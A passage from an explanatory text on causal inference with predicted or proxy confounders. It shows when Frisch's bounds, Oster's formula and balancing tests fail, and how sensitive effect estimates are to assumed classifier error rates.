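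The methods fail when the prediction contains information about the treatment or outcome that the true confounder does not. The table shows the results of Frisch's two regressions for several temperature proxies from earlier examples, where the true effect is zero.

| Proxy | Adjusted estimate | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| Heat ratings | 0.125 | −0.67 to 0.125 |
| Prediction from sales and ratings | 0 | −1.06 to 0 |
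| Prediction from sales, ratings and deaths | −0.13 | −0.67 to −0.13 |
| Ratings that also reflect queues (a leak of 0.5) | −0.25 | −1.83 to −0.25 |

The last two ranges exclude the true value. The prediction from sales and ratings already gave the correct estimate of 0, and any correction for classical error makes it worse. Oster's formula would change it to −0.17, even with the correct R²max.

The balancing test has a similar weakness. If the text given to a model mentions the treatment, the model's predictions may differ between treated and untreated people even in a randomised trial. The test is informative about a predicted confounder only if the model had no access to the treatment, directly or through the text.

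An analyst can do without assumptions about the pattern of errors if the proxy is much more accurate. Chalak and Kim cite work by Krasker and Pratt (1986) on how closely a proxy must follow the true variable for an analyst to be sure of the sign of an effect. In the earlier example where each unit of ice cream adds 0.3 deaths, a reliability above 0.58 was enough to conclude that the effect is positive when the error was classical. If the error can take any form, the squared correlation between ratings and temperature has to exceed about 0.92.

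For a predicted label, the analyst can instead vary the assumed error rates separately for each treatment group. In the hospital example, assuming that the classifier recognises 90 percent of severe patients in both groups gives the correct effect of zero. If the analyst changes that figure to 85 percent for treated patients and keeps every other error rate at 10 percent, the estimated effect is −0.07. Changing it to 95 percent gives 0.04. An error of five percentage points in one assumed rate is enough to make a drug with no effect look protective or harmful.
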